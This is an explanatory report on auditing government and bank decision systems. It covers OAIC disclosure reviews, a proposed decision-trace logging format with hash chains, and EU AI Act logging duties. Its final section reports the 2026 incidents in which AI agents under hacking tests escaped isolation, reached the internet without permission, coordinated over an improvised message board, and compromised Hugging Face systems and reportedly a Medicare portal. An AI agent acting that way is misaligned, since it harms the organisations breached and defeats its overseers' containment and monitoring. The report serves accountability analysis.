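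The Court had the second kind of access and, for most of the algorithms, some of the third. It saw the models in use and found that their workings could usually be explained in outline. Irrgang (2021), in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*, places this work alongside the Court's annual audits of every ministry. A journalist or a rejected applicant would rarely get this much access. To calculate a reconstruction rate or a catch rate, the Court would also need to examine a sample of individual decisions, which its framework does not require.

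Outsourcing can also limit auditors' access. Both bodies that had outsourced their algorithms couldn't show that the supplier's IT controls worked, so the Court couldn't assess those controls either. This could affect many more systems, since organisations had bought at least 83 of the 287 in use or on trial in 2024. The Court recommends that ministers agree terms with suppliers when they buy an algorithm and then monitor compliance. Those terms should include a right for auditors to test the software and read its logs, because a supplier has much less reason to grant that right once it has been paid.

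## Checking what agencies disclose: the Australian Information Commissioner's review

The Dutch auditors could ask for internal documents, but most people who want to know whether software decided their case have only the agency's website. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates freedom of information and privacy, checked what the public could learn from the websites of 23 federal agencies. All 23 had legal authority to automate decisions, but only four disclosed that they did so.

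### Starting from the law

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) started its review with legislation, because searching government websites would have found only the agencies that mention automated decisions. Australian agencies generally let software make a decision only if an act of parliament allows it, usually in a clause about using a "computer program". One of the earliest clauses, from 2001, covers any decision under social security law. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* identifies 64 statutes with such clauses and 23 agencies that could use them. The OAIC could then see which of these agencies had published nothing about automated decisions.

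The reviewers then searched as an ordinary person might. They read each agency's AI transparency statement, which must publicly explain how the agency uses AI. They also read its plan under the Information Publication Scheme, the part of the Freedom of Information Act that requires agencies to publish certain information without waiting for a request. On each website they searched for the phrase "automated decision", and for "decision" together with words such as "automation". They looked elsewhere for news articles, reports and submissions that might reveal undisclosed systems, but did not ask the agencies themselves.

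The scheme covers "operational information", which includes the rules and practices an agency uses to make decisions about the public. The OAIC considers this to include the use of automation. If an agency fails to publish such a rule, the act protects people from any disadvantage they could lawfully have avoided by knowing about it. Suppose an online portal charges a higher fee for applications sent after 5 pm on 30 June, but the agency has never published this rule. A business that would have applied that morning could object to the higher fee, but only if it found out about the rule.

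### What the 23 agencies published

All 23 agencies published the required information pages, which varied a great deal in what they contained about automation:

| OAIC rating | What the agency disclosed | Agencies | Of these, with outside evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better practice | That it automates decisions, and clearly which ones or how | 0 | 0 |
| Positive practice | That it automates decisions, without clear details | 4 | 3 |
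| Partial reference | A mention of automation, without confirming its use | 9 | 2 |
| No reference | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| No evidence of use | Nothing | 9 | 0 |

The four agencies that made disclosures were the tax office, Services Australia, the Department of Veterans' Affairs, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. Veterans' Affairs listed the services for which it may use automation and the laws that allow it. The tax office provided a readable case study about one kind of tax credit. None of the four explained clearly how it used automation in practice, and none of the 23 had published guidelines or a policy on automation. One agency said it had a policy, but the reviewers couldn't find it on the website.

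Services Australia ran Robodebt, and the health department runs the aged-care assessment tool. The OAIC reviewed the department's website just before the tool became compulsory, and a year later the Ombudsman still called the tool a black box. A "positive practice" rating therefore shows that an agency discloses its use of automation, but not that people can understand or challenge its decisions.

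### How many silent agencies automate decisions?

IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only 17% of Australian Government agencies disclose their use of automated decisions. That figure covers only the 23 agencies reviewed, 4 of which disclosed their use. It isn't a compliance rate for those 23 either, because an agency with the authority to automate decisions may never have done so.

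The OAIC's results table shows outside evidence that three agencies automate decisions but had not disclosed it, while the text of its report counts only two. If the table is right, at least seven agencies automate decisions. The share of agencies automating decisions that disclose it could be as high as 57% (4 of 7), or as low as 17% (4 of 23) if all 23 agencies reviewed automate decisions.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the number, using a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Outside sources revealed three of the four agencies that had disclosed their use, or 75%. They revealed six agencies in total. If they also revealed 75% of all the agencies that automate decisions, the total would be about eight:

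```
estimated users = agencies that disclosed × agencies with outside evidence
                  / agencies in both groups
                = 4 × 6 / 3
                = 8
```

On this estimate, half of the agencies that automate decisions disclose it. The numbers are so small that one more or one fewer match among the four disclosing agencies would change the estimated total to 7 or 10. That total is probably too low, because large agencies like the tax office are more likely both to publish information about their systems and to attract press coverage. Outside sources may therefore reveal far fewer than 75% of the agencies that automate decisions without disclosing it.

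A web search can't show whether an agency that has not disclosed anything has something to disclose. A short letter to each of the 19 such agencies would have been a better way to find out. The OAIC has surveyed agencies before. In its *Information Publication Scheme review survey 2023*, 196 of the 209 agencies invited answered questions about their own compliance. Such a survey can't show whether the public can find a page, so it would make sense to do the web search first and then send the questions.

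### The fee calculator that the AI statement left out

One regulatory agency said in its AI transparency statement that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The OAIC found nothing on the agency's website about automated decisions. The reviewers then found the explanatory statement for one of the agency's regulations, a public document that sets out what the regulation does. It showed that the agency's online portal calculated fees automatically, and that the agency would not recover some costs from portal users because automation reduced those costs. The terms and conditions for applicants didn't mention the automation either.

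The AI statement could still be accurate, because a program that multiplies a company's turnover by a fixed rate is not AI in the usual sense. The agency could have a person check every use of AI while the portal calculated thousands of fees that nobody checked. But a company that read about "human oversight" would reasonably assume that someone had looked at its fee.

This gap is large because, according to the Attorney-General's Department, most automated decisions in the federal government come from relatively simple rule-based systems. Robodebt calculated averages by dividing by 26, so Human Services could have truthfully said the system used no AI. The OAIC therefore recommends that agencies disclose every type of automation they use, from simple calculators to machine learning.

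Some agencies also use the same wording in their AI statements. ANU Cybernetics runs a tracker that marks sentences appearing in more than one agency's statement. For example, one department's assurance that staff treat all AI output as a draft also appears in another agency's statement. The assurance may be true of both, but an auditor should check that each agency looked at its own systems before adopting it.

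### What the list and the searches can miss

The list of 23 agencies leaves out any agency that automates decisions without legal authority, which is arguably the worst case. It may also leave out agencies whose software only produces a score or recommendation for an official, because the official legally makes the decision. Authority to use a computer also doesn't make the rule it applies lawful: Services Australia had the 2001 power throughout Robodebt, but that power did not allow it to make up people's fortnightly income.

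The searches could also miss disclosures written in plain English, such as "the portal works out your fee", which contains none of the search terms. The review could not examine internal records, so an agency could keep a thorough inventory of its systems and still get the lowest rating. Because the review counted agencies rather than systems, an agency that disclosed only one of its 20 automated systems would count as disclosing.

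Agencies had a partial excuse for not disclosing their use of automation, because the OAIC's own guidelines did not tell them that operational information included it. This is one reason the OAIC did not name the agencies with poor ratings. Withholding the names seems fair, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the check on a particular agency or seeing whether it has improved.

The most useful of the OAIC's four recommendations is that every agency with the authority to automate decisions should state whether it does. An agency that has never used its authority would then have to say so, and anyone with evidence to the contrary could challenge the statement.

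### Registers and the number of systems they miss

A register contains a separate record for each system, so it can in principle help show what share of the systems in use the government has disclosed. The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common format for such records. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, a minister said that bodies had completed "a number of these records" under a mandatory rollout and that the government would publish them within weeks. Calculating the share disclosed would require both the exact number of records and the number of systems in use.

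Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has the same limitation. It is a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they introduce an automated decision system, and the answers determine which of four impact levels applies. Counting the published assessments doesn't show how many systems should have had one. The Dutch Court of Audit had to ask 70 organisations to list their AI systems before it could calculate that at most 18% of those in use were in the public register.

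Without such a list, an outsider can still estimate the share by finding systems through other sources and then checking whether each one is in the register. For example, they could collect 50 systems from government contracts, budget papers, court cases and explanatory statements. If 20 have a record, the estimate is 40%, though with only 50 systems the true share could plausibly be from 28% to 54%. The estimate would probably be too high, because a system important enough to appear in a contract or a court case is more likely to have a record than a spreadsheet that staff built themselves.

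### Checking a record against outside evidence

A system can have a complete record that is wrong. The department running the system usually writes the record itself, and it may describe an earlier version of the software or how managers think staff use it. Checking that every field contains text will not reveal this. An auditor has to compare individual claims with evidence from somewhere else:

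| What the agency has published | Evidence to compare it with | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about automation | Laws, contracts and tribunal decisions that mention software | The agency may have left out a system |
| A person reviews every decision | Override logs, review times and planted errors | The review may be a formality |
| The fee depends only on turnover | Test applications that differ in some other detail | The published rule may be incomplete |
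| A description of the software | Dates of changes to the software | The description may be out of date |

The OAIC's review covered only the first row. An outsider could do the same, but the other checks usually require the agency's cooperation or access to its records. The third check is the easiest to do well, since a test copy of the portal can calculate fees for hundreds of invented cases without affecting anyone. The same check would also be a good test of the aged-care rules the health department published in October 2026.

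### The planned federal framework

In July 2026 the Australian government announced AI safety priorities. One is a framework to regulate automated decisions by federal agencies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the work.

The framework responds to the Robodebt Royal Commission's 2023 recommendation. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), from the Attorney-General's Department, summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. Nearly 22 months later, the department still had no date for a draft. On 5 November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, called for a public register, compulsory audits and an oversight body with powers to investigate, according to Tin Tức TTXVN.

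Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed her own framework in a bill she introduced on 7 September 2026. It would require human oversight of high-risk automated decisions and a fast right to review, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also provide for a public register and audits by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill was still before the House of Representatives in November.

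New laws may expand what agencies can automate. iTnews reports that a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill would also make automated decisions harder to review. Senate committees already check whether bills would automate discretionary decisions and whether software might apply fixed criteria to cases that officials should decide on their merits, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026).

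The OAIC has also drafted new guidelines on what agencies must publish. In its response to the draft, the Attorney-General's Department (2026) asked what a "list of decisions" should contain, which could be legal provisions or general descriptions, such as decisions to grant or revoke a licence. Agencies should publish both, because applicants would find the descriptions more useful and auditors need the provisions to check whether the list is complete. The department also warned that publishing algorithms could raise concerns about fraud, national security and intellectual property. Agencies may need to keep a rule for detecting fraud secret, but secrecy seems hard to justify for a formula that calculates fees.

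From 10 December 2026, organisations have a separate duty under the Privacy Act to explain in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially and directly informs, decisions that could significantly affect people. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) notes that this can include a spreadsheet with formulas, so the duty avoids the main weakness of the AI statements. But it applies only if the program uses personal information. The department suggests that agencies could meet both duties by linking to their privacy policy from their freedom-of-information pages. That would work for a decision about a person's pension, but a portal that calculates a company's fee from its turnover may use no personal information, so the privacy policy might not mention it.

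## What a decision record must contain: a proposed logging scheme and its limits

An agency's disclosures can show that software makes a certain kind of decision, but an investigator needs a record of the individual decision to find out why one person's application failed. In 2026, Oleg Solozobov, an independent researcher, proposed a detailed format for such records in a series of single-author preprints, which deal mainly with fraud detection and lending. Most of the work is analysis. He tested parts of it on two public datasets but reports no trial in a working organisation.

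### Evidence that a step happened and evidence for judging it

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) separates compliance evidence, which shows that somebody followed a process, from governance evidence, which lets an outsider judge whether the process was adequate to the risks. The organisation must record governance evidence at the time of the decision, and an investigator must be able to use it to reconstruct and evaluate that decision.

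A form confirming that a caseworker reviewed a refusal is compliance evidence. Governance evidence would include the recommendation she saw, the documents she consulted and the reasons she wrote down that day. Reasons she writes after a complaint may be honest, but they can't show what she considered when she decided.

Solozobov lists four ways governance evidence fails. The organisation may not have captured the data, it may be unclear who was responsible, the logic may be impossible to recover, or news of bad outcomes may not reach the people in charge in time. Horizon's missing access logs illustrate the first failure, and the tribunal rulings that never reached the head of the Robodebt department illustrate the fourth.

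### The six parts of a record

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) sets out the proposed record field by field. It has six parts, shown here for an invented card payment:

| Part | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | The inputs, with their sources and versions | The amount, the shop and the customer's recent payments |
| Decision logic | The model's output, the rules applied and the final result | A fraud score, a rule about when to review, and "approve" |
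| Decision boundary | Other systems that fed the decision or will use it | A separate service that checks the customer's phone |
| Quality indicators | The system's confidence and the state of its data | The payment history is six hours old |
| Human override | Whether a person changed the result, and if so who, when and why | Nobody changed it |
| Time and integrity | The time, a sequence number and a link to the previous record | Record 48,112, at 14:03:07 |

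Every record must contain ten fields, including the result, the time and whether a person overrode the software. If somebody did, the record must also contain the original result, the new result, the reason for the change and a coded identity for the person. An organisation that followed the format could not have anonymous or unexplained overrides.

The format requires much less information when a reviewer agrees with the software. In the hypothetical benefits system from the first section, reviewers approved 460 wrong outputs. The agency should log each approval as a separate human decision. Otherwise, an auditor trying to learn how reviewers missed the errors might find neither the reviewer's name nor a reason for the approval.

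Solozobov concedes that the records can't distinguish a real override from a ceremonial one. A reviewer can type a plausible reason without having opened the file. The format has a field for the time between the software's output and the override, and a very short time may indicate a careless review. But an organisation still needs planted errors or a blind second review to find out how well reviewers judge cases.

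### A payment that scored 0.72

In one of Solozobov's examples, a fraud model gives a payment a risk score of 0.72. The bank sends payments to a reviewer only if they score 0.75 or higher, so this one goes through, and it later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator can replay the decision to check whether the software did what the bank had set it to do, but not to find out whether 0.75 was a suitable threshold.

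| | To replay the decision | To judge the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| In the record | The inputs, the model version, the rule version and how the score and rule were combined | The type of payment, the age of the data and the date of the model's last calibration |
| Elsewhere | The old model, the old rules and the code that prepared the inputs | The outcomes of similar payments, the cost of a review, and who chose 0.75 and why |

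The record identifies the versions of the model and rules but doesn't contain them, so the bank has to keep the old versions too. The published format has no separate field for the threshold. It lists only the thresholds that a decision crossed, and this payment crossed none, so the investigator would have to look up the 0.75 threshold in the archived rule.

If the replay gives 0.72 again, the software worked as intended. To judge the threshold, suppose the bank finds that 200 of 10,000 payments scoring between 0.70 and 0.75 were fraudulent. A review costs £5, reviewers catch 80% of frauds, and the average fraud costs £500. Reviewing all 10,000 would have cost £50,000 and saved 160 × £500 = £80,000, so the threshold was too high. With only 50 frauds, the saving would have been £20,000 and the threshold would have been reasonable, even though this payment was fraudulent. More generally, a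 review is worthwhile when:

```
chance of fraud > cost of review / (catch rate × loss)
                = 5 / (0.8 × 500)
                = 1.25%
```

For a £20,000 payment, the break-even chance is only about 0.03%. A threshold that suits small purchases may be far too high for large transfers, so the investigator needs to know the type and size of the payment.

The score may also have been wrong. In another of Solozobov's examples, a payment that should have scored 0.85 scores 0.62 because the customer's recent transactions haven't loaded yet. Replaying the stored inputs would give 0.62 every time, which would seem to confirm the score. The record preserves only what the software received, so somebody has to compare it with the source system to discover that data were missing.

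Few people would think to check the payments a bank lets through. When the bank wrongly blocks a payment, the customer may complain, which creates a file, but a fraudulent payment that goes through looks like any honest one until someone reports the loss.

### Which decisions get a full record

Solozobov proposes three levels of detail, because writing a full record for every decision would slow down the fastest systems:

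| Level | Size | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 200–500 bytes | Every decision |
| Sampled | 2–5 KB | Decisions that cross a set risk level or trigger an alert |
| Full | 5–20 KB | High-stakes or unusual decisions |

If the bank used its review threshold to decide which payments get full records, the payment that scored 0.72 would get only a lightweight record, which contains the result but not the inputs or the score. The investigator would learn little more than that the bank had approved the payment. A bank could avoid this by setting a much lower threshold for recording than for reviewing. It should also keep full records for a random sample of the payments below the recording threshold, because some of the worst errors will be in cases that the software rated as safe.

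Most public agencies don't need to save storage in this way. At 20 KB per full record, a payment company that handles 1,000 transactions a second would produce about 1.7 terabytes a day. The invented benefits agency, with 10,000 decisions, would produce 200 megabytes in total, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Solozobov recommends at least the middle level for every decision made by systems that count as high-risk under EU law.

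### What a hash chain can and cannot prove

The last part of the record contains a hash chain, which makes later changes to the log detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string called a digest. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different digest, and finding other data with the same digest is practically impossible. In a chain, each record includes the digest of the one before:

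```
digest 1 = hash(record 1)
digest 2 = hash(record 2 + digest 1)
digest 3 = hash(record 3 + digest 2)
```

If somebody alters record 1, its digest no longer matches the one stored in record 2. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later digest. An administrator who controls the whole log could do that, or could delete the most recent records and leave a shorter, still valid chain. The organisation can guard against this by sending the latest digest to an outsider, such as an audit office, every night. Anyone who then rewrote older entries would produce a digest that does not match the outsider's copy.

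A valid chain doesn't show that its entries were true when recorded. If Horizon's accounts had been in a hash chain, a transaction that a Fujitsu engineer inserted under a subpostmaster's name would still have received a valid digest. The chain also can't reveal a decision that never entered the log. Solozobov notes that proving who made an entry requires something more, such as a digital signature, and even a signature shows only whose key somebody used.

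Editing a sealed record breaks the chain, so information that arrives later, such as the discovery that a payment was fraudulent, goes into a new record that refers to the old one.

Tamper-evident logs are hard to reconcile with privacy law, which requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need and sometimes to erase it. Solozobov suggests storing digests of personal details instead of the details themselves. An investigator can then confirm that a document she already has is the one the software used, but can't recover a document that the organisation has erased.

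Digests may also protect people less than they seem to. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in well under a second to find the match. To prevent this, an organisation would need to mix a secret value into each digest. Alternatively, it could encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. This keeps the chain intact, but nobody can reconstruct the decision afterwards.

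### Which systems are easiest to record

Solozobov compares types of system by how many of the six parts they fill without extra logging. "Yes" means that the system produces the information by its nature, and "partly" means that the organisation has to add something:

| Part | Rule engine | Model plus rules | Model plus human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Yes | Partly | Partly |
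| Decision logic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision boundary | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Quality indicators | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Human override | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Time and integrity | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Share filled | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

AI agents fill none of the six fields. The mixed system does better than the model with a reviewer because its rules have explicit thresholds and fixed conditions for passing a case to a person, whereas reviewers often decide for themselves when to step in.

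In the record format, "decision boundary" means the links to other systems, but in the ratings Solozobov uses it to assess whether an auditor can read the threshold that separates one result from another. A rule engine has readable thresholds but doesn't automatically record which systems supplied its data. If all three systems got "partly" for their links to other systems, the shares would be 0.67, 0.33 and 0.17. The ranking would stay the same, so it is more reliable than the shares themselves.

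The ranking also measures how much a system records by default, not how much it could record. According to Solozobov's paper on the format, a pure machine-learning system can fill most of the fields once the organisation adds suitable logging. The record still doesn't capture the model's internal reasoning, because it contains only inputs and outputs.

A high score does not mean that a system is good, as Solozobov acknowledges. Robodebt's averaging formula would have ranked near the top because it was a simple rule.

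The ranking doesn't include people who decide without software. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can be easier to scrutinise than human minds. A recruiter may not know why she rejected someone, and an investigator can't rerun her decision with only the applicant's sex changed, a test that takes seconds with software.

Their argument depends on the organisation keeping the model and the data used to build it, so the argument supports record-keeping as much as automation. It also applies only to the software's part of the decision. When a caseworker makes the final decision, an investigator who can rerun the model still has to find out why the caseworker accepted its output.

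### Following data from one organisation to another

Many decisions depend on data from several organisations. A benefits agency may take a person's income from the tax office, which received it from an employer. Singh, Cobbe and Norval proposed recording this whole chain in *Decision Provenance* (2018), including the decision's inputs, type and effects. They point out that people usually lose sight of data once it passes to another organisation, or even another piece of software, which makes it hard to determine where something went wrong and who is responsible.

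Solozobov says that none of the sources he examined included links between systems, but Singh and colleagues had made these links central eight years earlier. He contributes a more concrete format, in which each record lists the identifiers of the earlier decisions it relied on. An investigator can then trace a refusal back to the record that caused it, but only if the other organisation keeps matching records and gives the investigator access to them.

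Provenance records could have exposed the flaw in Robodebt if they had stated the period each income figure covered. A caseworker or tribunal member would then have seen that "A$1,000 a fortnight" came from an annual total of A$26,000. Solozobov's format records each input's source and version, but has no specific field for the period it covers.

Reviewability, the approach of Cobbe and colleagues described in the first section, is broader still because it includes records of why an organisation commissioned a system and how the organisation set it up. The bank's reason for choosing 0.75 would be in a validation report or meeting minutes, not in the record of a payment. The simplest way to combine the approaches would be to link each decision record to the document in which somebody approved the current threshold.

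### A score for the evidence

A bank may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes a score for how good the available evidence is in the meantime. With the settings Solozobov used for fraud data, the formula is:

```
S = A × (0.20 C + 0.30 F + 0.30 R + 0.20 P)
A = min(1, C / 0.6) × min(1, R / 0.15)
```

*C* is completeness, the share of recent decisions whose outcomes the bank knows. *F* is freshness, which starts at 1 and shrinks by about 2% a day as the latest known outcomes get older. *R* is reliability, the model's F1 score, which measures how well it finds fraud without raising false alarms. *P* is representativeness, or how closely recent inputs resemble those the model learned from. *A* is a gate that lowers the whole score when completeness or reliability is too low, so high freshness and representativeness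 can't make up for it. A score of 0.8 or more counts as sufficient, and one below 0.5 as insufficient.

Solozobov tried this on 590,540 online transactions spread over 182 days. He trained a deliberately simple model on the first 30 days and then simulated a growing shortage of known outcomes. After 150 days, *C* was 0.40, *F* was 0.05, *R* was 0.142 and *P* was 0.629:

```
A = (0.40 / 0.6) × (0.142 / 0.15)           = 0.63
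S = 0.63 × (0.080 + 0.015 + 0.043 + 0.126)  = 0.17
```

The score had been 0.52 at day 30. Much of the fall would have happened anyway, because freshness halves every 35 days whatever happens to the model. The score also depends heavily on the gate, whose reliability setting is usually 0.7. He lowered it to 0.15 because the simple model could not come close to 0.7. With the usual setting, the score at day 30 would have been 0.13.

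A more basic problem is that none of the four quantities measures how well the organisation keeps its decision records. A bank with many recent outcomes and a good model could score highly even if it had kept no records of its thresholds, rules or overrides. The score is therefore better for judging whether a bank still knows how well its model performs. To learn whether outsiders can reconstruct its decisions, the bank should sample them and calculate a reconstruction rate.

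### Monitoring without known outcomes

While it waits for outcomes, an organisation can check whether its inputs or the model's scores have changed. One common measure is the population stability index, which sorts values into bands and compares the share in each band with an earlier period:

```
PSI = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)
```

With two score bands, the index is 0.17 if the share of payments that get a low score falls from 50% to 30%. The financial industry often treats anything above 0.2 as a warning.

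Solozobov tested three monitors on the fraud data by adding random noise to some inputs, changing the recorded outcomes, or doing both:

| What he changed | Periods in which the monitors reacted |
|---|---|
| Inputs only | 5 of 5 |
| Inputs and outcomes | 5 of 5 |
| Outcomes only | 0 of 5 |

In the last test, the true evidence score fell to 0.008, but the monitors' estimate was 0.294, exactly what it would have been if nothing had changed. This was inevitable because such monitors use only the inputs and the model's scores. If criminals learn to make payments that look just like those of ordinary customers, the monitors can't detect the change. They would also have missed Robodebt's error, because they detect only change and the averaging rule was wrong from the beginning.

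Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, repeated the exercise with about 1.37 million loans made through Lending Club, an American lender, between 2008 and 2018. He trained a model on only the 2008 loans and used four monitors. Two of them raised alarms in 2009, before he had altered the data, and all four did from 2012 onward. The combined alarm was then at its maximum, so it could not rise when he added noise to the data. Staff would soon learn to ignore an alarm that had been on for seven years, although he describes this as a stress test, and a real lender would retrain its model more often.

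The underlying measurements did rise when he added noise. But he saw this by comparing them with the same data without noise, which a real lender wouldn't have. He also counted detections in the fraud test by comparing with undisturbed data, so 5 out of 5 probably overstates how well the monitors would do in practice.

The best way to detect changes that don't show up in the inputs is to find out some outcomes early. A bank could contact the customers behind 300 randomly chosen approved payments each month. If fraud rose from 2% to 8% of approved payments, the bank would expect to find 24 frauds instead of 6. This is harder for loans, because borrowers take time to default, and impossible for rejected job applicants, because nobody learns how they would have performed.

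### How record-keeping changes the work it records

Chappidi and colleagues call the side effects of such schemes "accountability capture". Before an organisation can record an activity, it has to divide the work into steps a computer can track, then get staff to follow them. The records then affect how people behave. The idea comes from Philip Agre, who described in the 1990s how companies reorganised work so that computers could track it.

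The survey by Chappidi and colleagues also found that record-keeping was widespread, and that the records organisations wanted for their own purposes could conflict with those outside bodies required. The researchers warn that records kept to hold an organisation to account often contain information about its employees and the people its systems affect, which creates risks of surveillance.

The field in Solozobov's format that shows how quickly a person overrode the software could help an auditor find careless reviews, but a manager could also use it to rank caseworkers by speed. Caseworkers who knew that short times looked suspicious could leave a file open for three minutes before clicking. The format replaces names with codes, but in an office with four reviewers everyone would soon know whose code was whose. An agency could reduce the problem by showing individual times to auditors but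 only team totals to managers.

Solozobov accepts that staff could come to fill in his scheme's fields without thinking. The reason for an override is probably the field most at risk, because it takes the most effort to complete honestly. If half the reasons in a log are identical, an auditor should read the case files before relying on any of the reasons.

### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

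The Act doesn't prescribe a data format for these logs, and Solozobov wants to supply one. He treats tamper resistance as one of Article 12's requirements, but the article doesn't mention tampering, so an organisation could probably comply with it without a hash chain.

An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules.

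Many systems will be exempt from these duties. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but excludes software that detects financial fraud, so the bank in the 0.72 example might not have to keep these logs at all. Software that only applies rules written by people generally doesn't count as AI under the Act, so it would probably be exempt too. Yet Solozobov's ranking suggests that rule engines are the easiest systems to record.

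Six months is also short for some of the decisions the Act does cover. According to Solozobov, lenders may wait 12 to 36 months to find out whether a consumer loan was a mistake. A lender that deleted its logs after six months would usually lose the record of a decision before learning whether the decision was right.

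## AI agents: reconstructing who did what after the 2026 incidents

AI agents came last in Solozobov's comparison of how well different systems record their decisions. These agents are usually built on language models, use tools such as a web browser or a database, and can divide a task among themselves. After two incidents in 2026, investigators had to work out what such agents had done and who was accountable for it.

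### No single decision point

Solozobov describes three problems that agents create for accountability. No single step contains the decision (decision diffusion), the evidence is scattered over separate records (evidence fragmentation), and it is unclear who is responsible (responsibility ambiguity).

If the invented benefits agency from the first section used agents, one might split each claim into parts and pass them to others. A second would fetch the claimant's income from the tax office. A third, run by a contractor, would summarise her medical letters, and a fourth would draft a decision for a caseworker to confirm. If the summary left out a diagnosis, she could lose her benefit, and an investigator who read only the fourth agent's record would find nothing wrong, because that agent had applied the rules correctly to the information it received.

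She would need to obtain and match records from the agency, the contractor, the tax office and the company that supplies the language model. If each of the four kept a usable record of 90% of claims, and the gaps were independent, she could follow only 66% of claims (0.9⁴) from start to finish. The contractor could say it followed the agency's instructions, the agency could say it relied on the contractor, and the model's supplier could say it never saw the claim.

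Solozobov did not test this part of his work on real agents either, but the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, provides some evidence for all three problems.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

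Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and identify the stolen credentials. The company could tell that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who was running them.

OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but did not yet know that the transcripts concerned Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The attribution therefore depended on the two companies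 comparing their records, and would have been much harder if either had deleted its records or refused to talk.

### Times to detection, attribution and notification

Three intervals describe how quickly organisations responded:

```
time to detection    = from the start of the activity until someone notices it
time to attribution  = from the start until someone identifies who ran the agents
time to notification = from when the responsible organisation knows
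                       until it tells the affected party
```

In the other incident, an AI agent reportedly gained access on 18 June 2026 to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government on 10 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 July | 18 June |
| Time to detection | About 2–5 days for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI | 44–74 days for OpenAI |
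| Time to attribution | 9 days | Unknown |
| Time to notification | Same day | 10–40 days |
| From the start until the affected party learned of OpenAI's role | 9 days | 84 days |

The Medicare figures are ranges because we know only that OpenAI discovered the access in August, not the exact day. They also assume that the government heard about the access from OpenAI. If OpenAI discovered it on 1 August, it took 44 days to notice and another 40 to tell the government. If it discovered it on 31 August, those figures are 74 and 10 days. An early discovery would suggest slow disclosure, while a late one would suggest poor monitoring.

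Even 40 days would be quick compared with how long Services Australia, which administers Medicare, has often taken to report its own data breaches. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, auditors found that the agency took at least 50 days to report 117 of 165 known breaches to the privacy regulator. The comparison is rough, because these figures cover 2018–19 to 2024–25 and concern reports to a regulator, and it doesn't make a 40-day delay acceptable.

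The eight days in the table end with an alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which nobody at OpenAI connected with Hugging Face until the next day. But OpenAI had received earlier warnings about its agents. In late May one of its teams noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same kind of hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected server offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

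The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the attack, so if it counts as detection, the time to detection is minus 14 days. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A company could report a very short detection time for an incident it had the information to prevent, so it should also report how long it took to act on the first alert. OpenAI began permanently shutting down the tests 22 days after the 27 June alert.

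### How investigators counted the agents

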